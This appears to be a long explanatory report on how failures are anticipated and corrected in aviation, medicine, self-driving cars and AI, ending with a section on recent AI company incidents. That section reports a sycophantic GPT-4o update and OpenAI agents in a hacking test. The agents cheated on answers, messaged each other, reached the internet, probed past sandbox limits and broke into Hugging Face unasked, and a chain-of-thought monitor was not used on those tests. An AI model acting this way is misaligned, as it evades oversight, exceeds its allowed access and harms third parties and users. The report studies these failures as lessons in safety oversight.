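For this cluster, the researchers wrote a threat model, a short description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker wants to humiliate, take revenge on or extort money from someone. He knows everything about the AI system because he designed it, and he can learn about his victim from public sources or by deception. He can then spread a fake video that drives the victim to suicide or exposes her to a violent mob. This worse outcome was close to harms already recorded, since the paper notes that some targets of deepfake pornography had reported thoughts of suicide.

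To find a countermeasure, the researchers asked how the lethal version could have ended without a death. They imagined an emergency team with very little time. Filters would try to block the video. If they failed, a program would analyse posts and the connections between accounts for large patterns of harassment and alert a human operator, who could ask social services to contact the victim and offer help. Aliman and colleagues also recommended hotlines, temporary shelters and public education to reduce the stigma.

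The threat model helps because, with filters alone, nobody would be responsible for the victim once the video had spread. But Aliman and colleagues only propose the countermeasure and did not test whether such a program would find victims in time or how many innocent conversations it would flag. Each detail added to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. A planner could spend the whole budget preparing for this video and this mob and be unprepared for a different attack. They partly guard against this by working with clusters and asking for many stories about each.

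### What has happened since 2020

The paper warns readers not to treat its analysis as a prediction, so later events cannot prove it right or wrong. But they do give some idea of whether the threshold for closer study picked out the right dangers.

Non-consensual sexual imagery remained in the clusters on harassment and voyeurism. It has since become so widespread that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a harm that researchers should measure with population surveys instead of incident counts. The European Union has also legislated to ban AI-generated intimate imagery. The researchers were therefore right to give the subject more attention, although its spread does not show how many people have died as a result.

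Incidents such as deepfake-enabled scams had been rising steadily in a public database up to October 2025, according to TIME, but nobody can say with confidence how fast the risk itself is growing. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams were doing more harm relative to people's exposure to them. They had to classify the trend as unknown, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

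A lethal threshold is poorly suited to fraud because it is based on the worst outcome of a single event, which leaves out the combined harm of many moderate ones. A thousand thefts the size of the $243,000 voice-clone fraud would cost $243 million, but each would fall below level 4 unless somebody died. The researchers recommended passwords, identity cards and secret phrases that colleagues agree on offline to protect against fraud, but they left fraud out of the search for worse versions.

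The discarded cluster on persuasive AI raises a more serious doubt. It covered social media that weakens critical judgement, and people's mistaken beliefs about the minds of robots. Mengesha and colleagues describe several suicides between 2024 and 2026 of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. If those allegations are right, the kind of failure in this cluster did turn out to have a lethal form, though the match is loose because chatbots of this kind hardly existed in 2020.

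Two or three clusters are too few to show whether the method works, but they do suggest an easy adjustment. Researchers could also keep a cluster when its plausible total harm is high, even if no single event is lethal. They could record why they discarded each of the others, so that someone else can reconsider the decision when circumstances change.

### The databases

A search that starts from past events can only be as good as its list of events. Aliman and colleagues had to compile theirs by hand, but researchers can now use two large public databases.

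Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. It depends on few people, since 123 named contributors had supplied about 84 per cent of all submissions.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and language models then sort the events. In the same 2026 count, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

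The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a violation of rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine and the child falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist warns the parent in time, it is a hazard. The AI Incident Database has no separate category for hazards and counts a "near harm" as an incident.

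The distinction is useful for downward counterfactuals because a hazard already includes the early steps of a worse event. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out how governments and others could report both kinds of event in the same format. It reduces 88 possible questions to 29, seven of which are mandatory. The mandatory questions cover the report's title, description, supporting material and submitter, as well as the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it.

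This short list makes reporting easy, but it leaves out much of what an investigator needs. The name and version of the AI system are optional, as are the steps for reproducing the failure. Without the version, the pharmacy's engineers could not have connected the wrong doses to Monday's update. None of the 29 questions covers how the event could have been worse, although the person who saw it happen may be the best person to judge that. The OECD plans to accept reports from the public, and could then test the format and add such a question.

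### What a rising count means

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The increase could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists write about them more.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for one harm. They estimated how many times Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

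| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, total harm grew by about two thirds while each conversation became safer. The estimates apply OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, which may behave differently. The researchers' model also gives this interpretation a probability of only about 59 per cent. Still, the example shows why a regulator should not judge a safeguard by the number of incidents alone.

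The same study found many duplicates in the OECD monitor. A search for cases of this kind in 2025 returned 77 entries, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Duplicates occur partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after a death can appear as a new event.

### What the databases miss

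Duplicates make the count too high, but missing events are probably the larger problem. For an event to enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues point out that losses at these six stages compound. If half the events that reached each stage passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

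Incident records also leave out some harms and perspectives more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that none included a child's own account. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

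Coverage may also decline as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention increases the number of reports while familiarity reduces it, and its authors suspect that under-reporting dominates. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes have gained share of coverage while others have lost it. Reports on a theme could therefore decline even while the harm continues.

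These gaps affect the search for worse versions more than they might seem to. A cluster survives if researchers find a lethal version of even one event in it, so a cluster with many recorded events has more chances. Suppose they have a one in ten chance of thinking of a lethal version for any given event, independently of the others. A cluster of n events then survives with probability

1 − 0.9^n.

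That is 19 per cent for a cluster of two events and 88 per cent for a cluster of twenty. A danger might be discarded only because journalists rarely cover it. Researchers could correct for this by spending more time on each event in the smaller clusters.

Press reports tend to lack the details that explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse the causes if the reports stay inside the company. Without knowing why a failure stopped where it did, outsiders can only guess how it might have continued. Laws that require reporting may eventually provide some of this information.

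A corrective loop needs people who act on the information, but there is little evidence so far that these databases have led anyone to change a rule or a product. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found strong demand for better data on trends. One adviser on EU policy thought a central source would help officials update the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

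### Near misses and dangers without precedent

Near misses are the most useful events for this method and the hardest to find. Woo complains that nobody routinely compiles catalogues of them, even for natural disasters, and he cites research that nine out of ten counterfactual thoughts are about how things could have gone better rather than worse. Businesses that use AI also have a commercial reason to keep near misses quiet. If a pharmacist catches an AI's wrong dose in time, the pharmacy gains nothing by telling a newspaper. Aviation has confidential reporting for near misses.

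Security researchers fill part of the gap by attacking systems and publishing the results before criminals attack them. Two of the eight surviving clusters in the 2020 analysis consist of such research. A researcher who fools a medical AI system in a laboratory exposes a weakness in the software but may learn little about how tired staff in a busy hospital would respond to it.

Recorded failures are even less useful for anticipating dangers with no precedent. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 230,000 people. Woo argues that analysts could have anticipated it by imagining that an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra had happened about 1,000 kilometres further north-west. The tsunami from the 1833 earthquake mostly spent its force in the open ocean. He accepts that analysts could not have anticipated the 2004 disaster this way without knowing about the earlier earthquake.

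AI has a much shorter history than earthquakes, and AI systems keep changing. None of the 15 clusters from 2020 concerned AI agents that take harmful actions nobody requested, because the collected articles reported no such event.

Aliman and colleagues' last cluster began with face-recognition systems that failed when people put on masks. In the worse version they imagined, a faster and deadlier disease spreads while hospitals rely on medical AI trained on outdated data. They could not say what the disease would be, so they recommended measures that do not depend on knowing it in advance. Developers would release systems in phases, as with vaccines, and keep testing and updating them. Hospitals would have a human team ready to take over if an operator notices results going wrong, however well the system has performed in the past.

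## How well have such loops worked in aviation, medicine and self-driving cars?

Phased release with continued testing comes from medicine, where companies test a new drug before approval and regulators watch its effects afterwards. Aviation has had a system for learning from mistakes since the 1970s, and American regulators have been building one for self-driving cars since 2021. In all three industries, people have often noticed a dangerous fault long before anyone acted on it.

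### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2016), the Federal Aviation Administration had learned of United's near miss but had no way to share it with other airlines.

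The FAA opened a safety reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. Pilots had good reason to agree, since the FAA could suspend their licences. NASA could not punish them, so it took over receiving the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

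A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a hazard can send NASA a report. Analysts read it, remove anything that would identify the sender, and pass the lesson on to people who can use it. The analysts have more than 175,000 hours of combined flying time, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes how confidentiality and limited immunity protect people who report. Under limited immunity, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends too early therefore has a selfish reason to describe the mistake, which the pharmacy with the faulty chatbot lacked.

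By 2016 NASA had received over 1.3 million reports. The contrast with the FAA's empty programme suggests that who receives the reports matters a great deal. But James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had also insisted on strong immunity, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from each change.

As with the AI incident databases, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset. Falling accident rates would not prove that reporting made flying safer, because flying changed in other ways too. After the same TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, simulators and radar also improved. To isolate the effect of reporting, researchers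 would have to trace particular reports to particular changes, then compare airports or airlines that made a change with others that did not.

Aviation also separates the people who investigate accidents from the people who make the rules. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and issues recommendations, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone. It can therefore criticise the regulator without judging its own work.

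After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in January 2013, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the aircraft's certification. In November 2014 it identified inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and lax FAA oversight of Boeing, but it had no power to correct these problems. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 28 months later. The *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020 by the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee, found strikingly similar problems in that aircraft's certification.

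### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

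Boeing had a warning six years before the crash, when one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, citing an inspector general's review, reports that the FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the crash.

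The problem was detected and diagnosed quickly. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The agency's head later wrote that it had by then determined that the permanent remedy was to redesign the program. On 3 December, FAA engineers estimated that without a redesign, even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life. The House Transportation Committee gives that life as 30 years for 4,800 aircraft, although Good Morning America put it at about 45 years.

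The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and a rough calculation shows why seven months might have looked like an acceptable wait. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001 crashes per aircraft per year.

By March 2019, 387 aircraft were in service. A fleet of that size would have roughly one chance in forty of losing an aircraft in the seven months before the fix.

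That reassuring figure depends on the FAA engineers' assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If ten in 100 would fail, the expected number of crashes is ten times higher, and the chance of at least one crash in seven months is about one in five. There was little evidence for the one-in-100 assumption. One of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault on consecutive days in the same aircraft, and the second crew had crashed.

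According to HSToday, a security news site, a later review by the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own procedure for assessing risk after an accident. But the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations and had not updated the procedure's guidance for over a decade. Congress also commissioned the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The Columbian's article on that evaluation, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, describes subjective judgments that were used in place of data and expressed as very precise probabilities.

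The estimate may not have reached the people with the most authority. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". The House Transportation Committee could not establish which senior officials had known about the estimate. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft and proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading.

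On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded that aircraft model, but the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so. On the morning of 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami overlaid flight data from the two crashes and described a part from the wreckage that was consistent with an MCAS failure. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, four and a half months after the first crash.

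The FAA said it had acted on data. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that officials waited after the second crash to get and interpret more detailed data, and did not overrule their own staff. This answers the suspicion of a cover-up, but the FAA still put the burden of proof in the wrong place. It required evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it, even though it already had an estimate of 15 crashes and knew of a design fault. The foreign regulators grounded the aircraft on less information and were right. Passengers in their countries were safer because more than one authority had the power to act.

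The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. The agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that Boeing rewrote the software so that two flight computers worked at the same time. Boeing also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight of certification and add new safety reporting requirements.

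After these changes, the FAA was much quicker to ground aircraft, but its supervision of Boeing's factory remained weak. When a panel came off a 737-9 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day. It later refused to let Boeing expand production while 171 aircraft awaited inspection (FAA, 2024). That October, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) called those processes "not effective" in its title.

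### Vioxx, from approval to withdrawal

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it on volunteers, usually several thousand. These trials can miss harms that are rare, take years to appear or mostly affect people the trials left out. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, mainly by collecting reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug has harmed someone.

These reports work best for unusual injuries. Doctors would immediately suspect a drug that turned patients' skin blue, but if a drug caused heart attacks in 70-year-olds, each case would look like an ordinary heart attack. Doctors and patients also fail to report more than 90 per cent of serious reactions, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

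Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 20 May 1999. Merck's VIGOR trial then compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, but patients who took it had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the heart attack rates as 0.5 per cent for Vioxx and 0.1 per cent for naproxen. The results went to the FDA in June 2000.

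The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protective. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. There were few heart attacks in total, so chance could have exaggerated the gap, but a protective effect from naproxen, the safer explanation for Merck, was still less likely than harm from Vioxx.

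A trial against a placebo could have settled the question. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to request further safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label. The warning about heart attacks and strokes appeared in April 2002. In September 2004, a trial called APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo and found that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month, more than four years after the VIGOR trial.

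Merck controlled much of the evidence in the meantime. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another Merck trial, whose published article omitted some participants' deaths. The article's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft.

Researchers agree that Vioxx harmed people but not on how many. The same article cites an estimate by Graham and colleagues (2005) of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the worldwide total might be 1.3 million. They apply APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to the 80 million people who took the drug:

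80,000,000 × 16/1,000 ≈ 1.3 million.

This estimate is probably too high, because it treats a patient who took Vioxx for two weeks like one who took it for years. Their own study found a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use. The APPROVe figure, however, comes from patients with no history of heart disease, and many real users were older and sicker. The true number could be far from either estimate.

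Medical records might have revealed the harm from Vioxx without a trial. Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked for it in British doctors' records from 1999 to 2004. When they compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, they found a significant association with Vioxx after three years of sales. When they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with that patient's earlier use, they found one after two years. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found an earlier sign in American hospital data, a sharp rise in heart attacks within eight months of the launch.

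Like Woo with the attacks of 11 September, these researchers had the benefit of hindsight. An official who searched thousands of combinations in 2001 would also have found many false alarms. Comparing patients with themselves can also mislead, because sales of a new drug rise quickly and patients are more likely to be taking it later for that reason alone. Even so, routine searches would have strengthened the suspicion that VIGOR had raised.

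They might also have tested the claim about naproxen. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* describes an analysis of 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds of serious heart disease were 3.58 times as high on large doses of Vioxx as on celecoxib, a similar drug. The odds on naproxen were 1.14 times as high as for people who had stopped taking such painkillers. The review concludes from this that naproxen was protective, but a ratio above 1 suggests a higher risk.

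*Getting It Right* reports that after Vioxx's withdrawal, an expert committee recommended severe warnings for two similar drugs, celecoxib and valdecoxib, and the FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. That addressed the main failure in the Vioxx case, where the FDA had a serious warning but no decisive study to follow it up.

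### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The employee behind the wheel was supposed to intervene but was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to investigate the crash. It gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Carl Macrae, a researcher who analysed the crash, also pointed to gaps in safety expertise and leadership and to the lack of a formal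 safety management system, according to *The AI Two-Step*.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day. When it resumed them that December, it put two people in each car again. If investigators had looked only at the operator, Uber could have replaced her and left the next one alone with the same task.

The main issue in the Cruise case was what the company told regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over, because its software had her position wrong.

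Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company focused its public statements on the human driver and left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles and suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

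Cruise updated the software the following month. It later paid $112,500 to a California regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, plus a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt it far more, because it could no longer operate in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### The American crash-reporting order

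A 2021 NHTSA order required Cruise's reports. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets certain conditions.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow, and companies report less serious crashes monthly. Companies must report an alleged crash before verifying it, which shortens the lag but makes some first reports inaccurate.

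In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep its crash-reporting order for three more years and said it was planning a permanent rule. A 2025 amendment had already reduced the paperwork, and NHTSA now expects companies to spend about 19,000 hours a year on reports, down from about 31,000. It rejected requests to add near misses and total mileage to the reports, largely because of the extra burden.

Without near-miss reports, NHTSA might receive no report of a car that almost hits a child until another car hits one. TWA's pilots were in a similar position in 1974. Nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports without mileage, and a company with 50 crashes in ten million miles may be safer than one with 20 crashes in one million. NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant for comparing companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates.

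It is hard to tell how much difference the data have made. NHTSA says in its notice that reports on Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations, but it does not list them there or say how many ended in a recall. It keeps recall information in a separate system, so the public can see the crashes and the recalls but not which crash report led to which recall. If NHTSA published those connections, outsiders could judge whether the order prevents crashes or mainly records them.

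### What AI regulators could borrow

The time from a strong warning to withdrawal varied enormously.

| Product | Strong warning | Who withdrew it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Death in Tempe, March 2018 | Uber | 1 day |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | Dragging in San Francisco, October 2023 | California | 22 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | FAA, after foreign regulators | 4½ months |
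| Vioxx | VIGOR results, June 2000 | Merck | 4 years 3 months |

The delay was longest where people could most easily dispute the cause. Nobody doubted that the Uber car had killed Herzberg, but Merck could claim that the difference in heart attacks arose because naproxen, the comparison drug, protected patients. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the delays may also have differed because it is easier to stop a test programme than to withdraw a popular drug. Many harms from AI will be more like Vioxx. If a chatbot makes some anxious users worse, their decline can be blamed on the anxiety they already had.

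Protected reporting needs a trusted recipient and a promise of protection that the authorities keep. The FAA's promise matters to pilots because they have licences to lose. Most AI engineers have no licence, and they are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing company secrets. A reporting system for AI would have to protect them from their employers as well as from the regulator.

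Independent investigation should also work for AI, provided that companies keep records that serve the purpose of a flight recorder and let investigators read them. Slow investigations would be a problem, since the one into the Uber crash took 20 months, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. Findings about the company would probably remain useful for longer than findings about the software, because Uber's poor supervision of its operators, for example, would have been dangerous with any version of its program.

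Withdrawing a product could be even faster for AI than for aircraft. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers in minutes, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator would also need to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a withdrawal. Otherwise officials may wait for proof, as the FAA did, while the number of users grows.

Other advantages of these industries are harder to reproduce. Airlines count flights and pharmacists count prescriptions, so researchers can calculate a rate of harm. AI companies can count conversations, but a request for a recipe and a question about suicide carry different risks. Researchers also need to compare users with people who have not used the product, and there may be few such people if nearly everyone uses a chatbot. They could instead compare the same users before and after an update, as Moslemzadeh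 and colleagues compared patients with themselves.

Vioxx tablets did not change between 1999 and 2004, so five years of records described one product. A chatbot might change every month, and records from before an update may be of little use for judging the current system. Frequent updates also let a company correct a fault sooner, if it can find the cause. Investigators traced the Lion Air crash to a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees and a program that relied on it. Even so, Boeing took until November 2020 to return the aircraft to service. Engineers may not find a faulty part in a language model, and could not be sure that an update had removed the fault rather than made it less frequent.

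## How have AI companies anticipated and corrected failures since 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI could restore the previous version, so it did not need to find a faulty part in the model.

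OpenAI finished withdrawing the update about five days after starting its release, but had already missed a chance to stop it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

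Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to real users, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

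The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. People who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the test had the same bias as the new training signal. The testers' unease was more useful because it didn't depend on what users enjoyed.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' comments and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's written instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it started to restore the old version. Like the imaginary pharmacy, it limited the fault before correcting it. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault could still reach many of them in three days.

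The company promised to test future releases for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to block a release over deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In 2026 the most serious known failures happened during the companies' own research, before any release. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

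OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal service. OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work separately and without internet access. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant this behaviour was.

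On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, and it stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, and by 8 July it had cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also unintentionally erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. On 8 July agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

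This correction failed because the security team repaired the damage it could see without diagnosing the cause, which was that agents were cooperating to get around their limits. Someone at OpenAI had the missing information. Similarly, some FAA engineers had estimated 15 further crashes while the head of aviation safety described the first as a one-off.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI had also seen the general tendency in another model. In a July post, it said that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computer where it worked.

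Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI that the company learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

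### Why OpenAI did not notice sooner

OpenAI already had a monitor that could have caught the agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The company used it mainly on training runs and on models its employees were using, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not run it on the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

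The tests also lacked other safeguards that OpenAI gives its released models. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose to learn what the models were capable of. It later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during such tests, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Testing a model's full hacking ability is reasonable, but a model that is free to show that ability needs stronger barriers around it than a released one.

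The design of the test made the incident worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's own version of the program did not check this, and the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

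In response to these findings, OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also began rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. If a very serious alert arrives and the people on call cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule requires evidence that it is safe to continue, rather than the evidence of danger that the FAA waited for before it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

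On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

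Two days earlier, OpenAI had published its technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published theirs. OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. That account is believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it may be incomplete.

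### Did the correction fail in September?

On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models for the second time in two months.

A configuration error let the model through, which was a different weakness from the software flaws that the July agents had exploited. But in August OpenAI had gone beyond promising to close the July gaps. It had announced network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service could not by itself give an agent internet access. By that standard, its correction of the barriers was incomplete.

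As before, the model was looking for a way past a restriction, even though OpenAI had been speeding up work on that problem since July. The September incident shows that OpenAI restarted training before it could rely on this work. The work could still succeed, because training of this kind takes time to affect a model.

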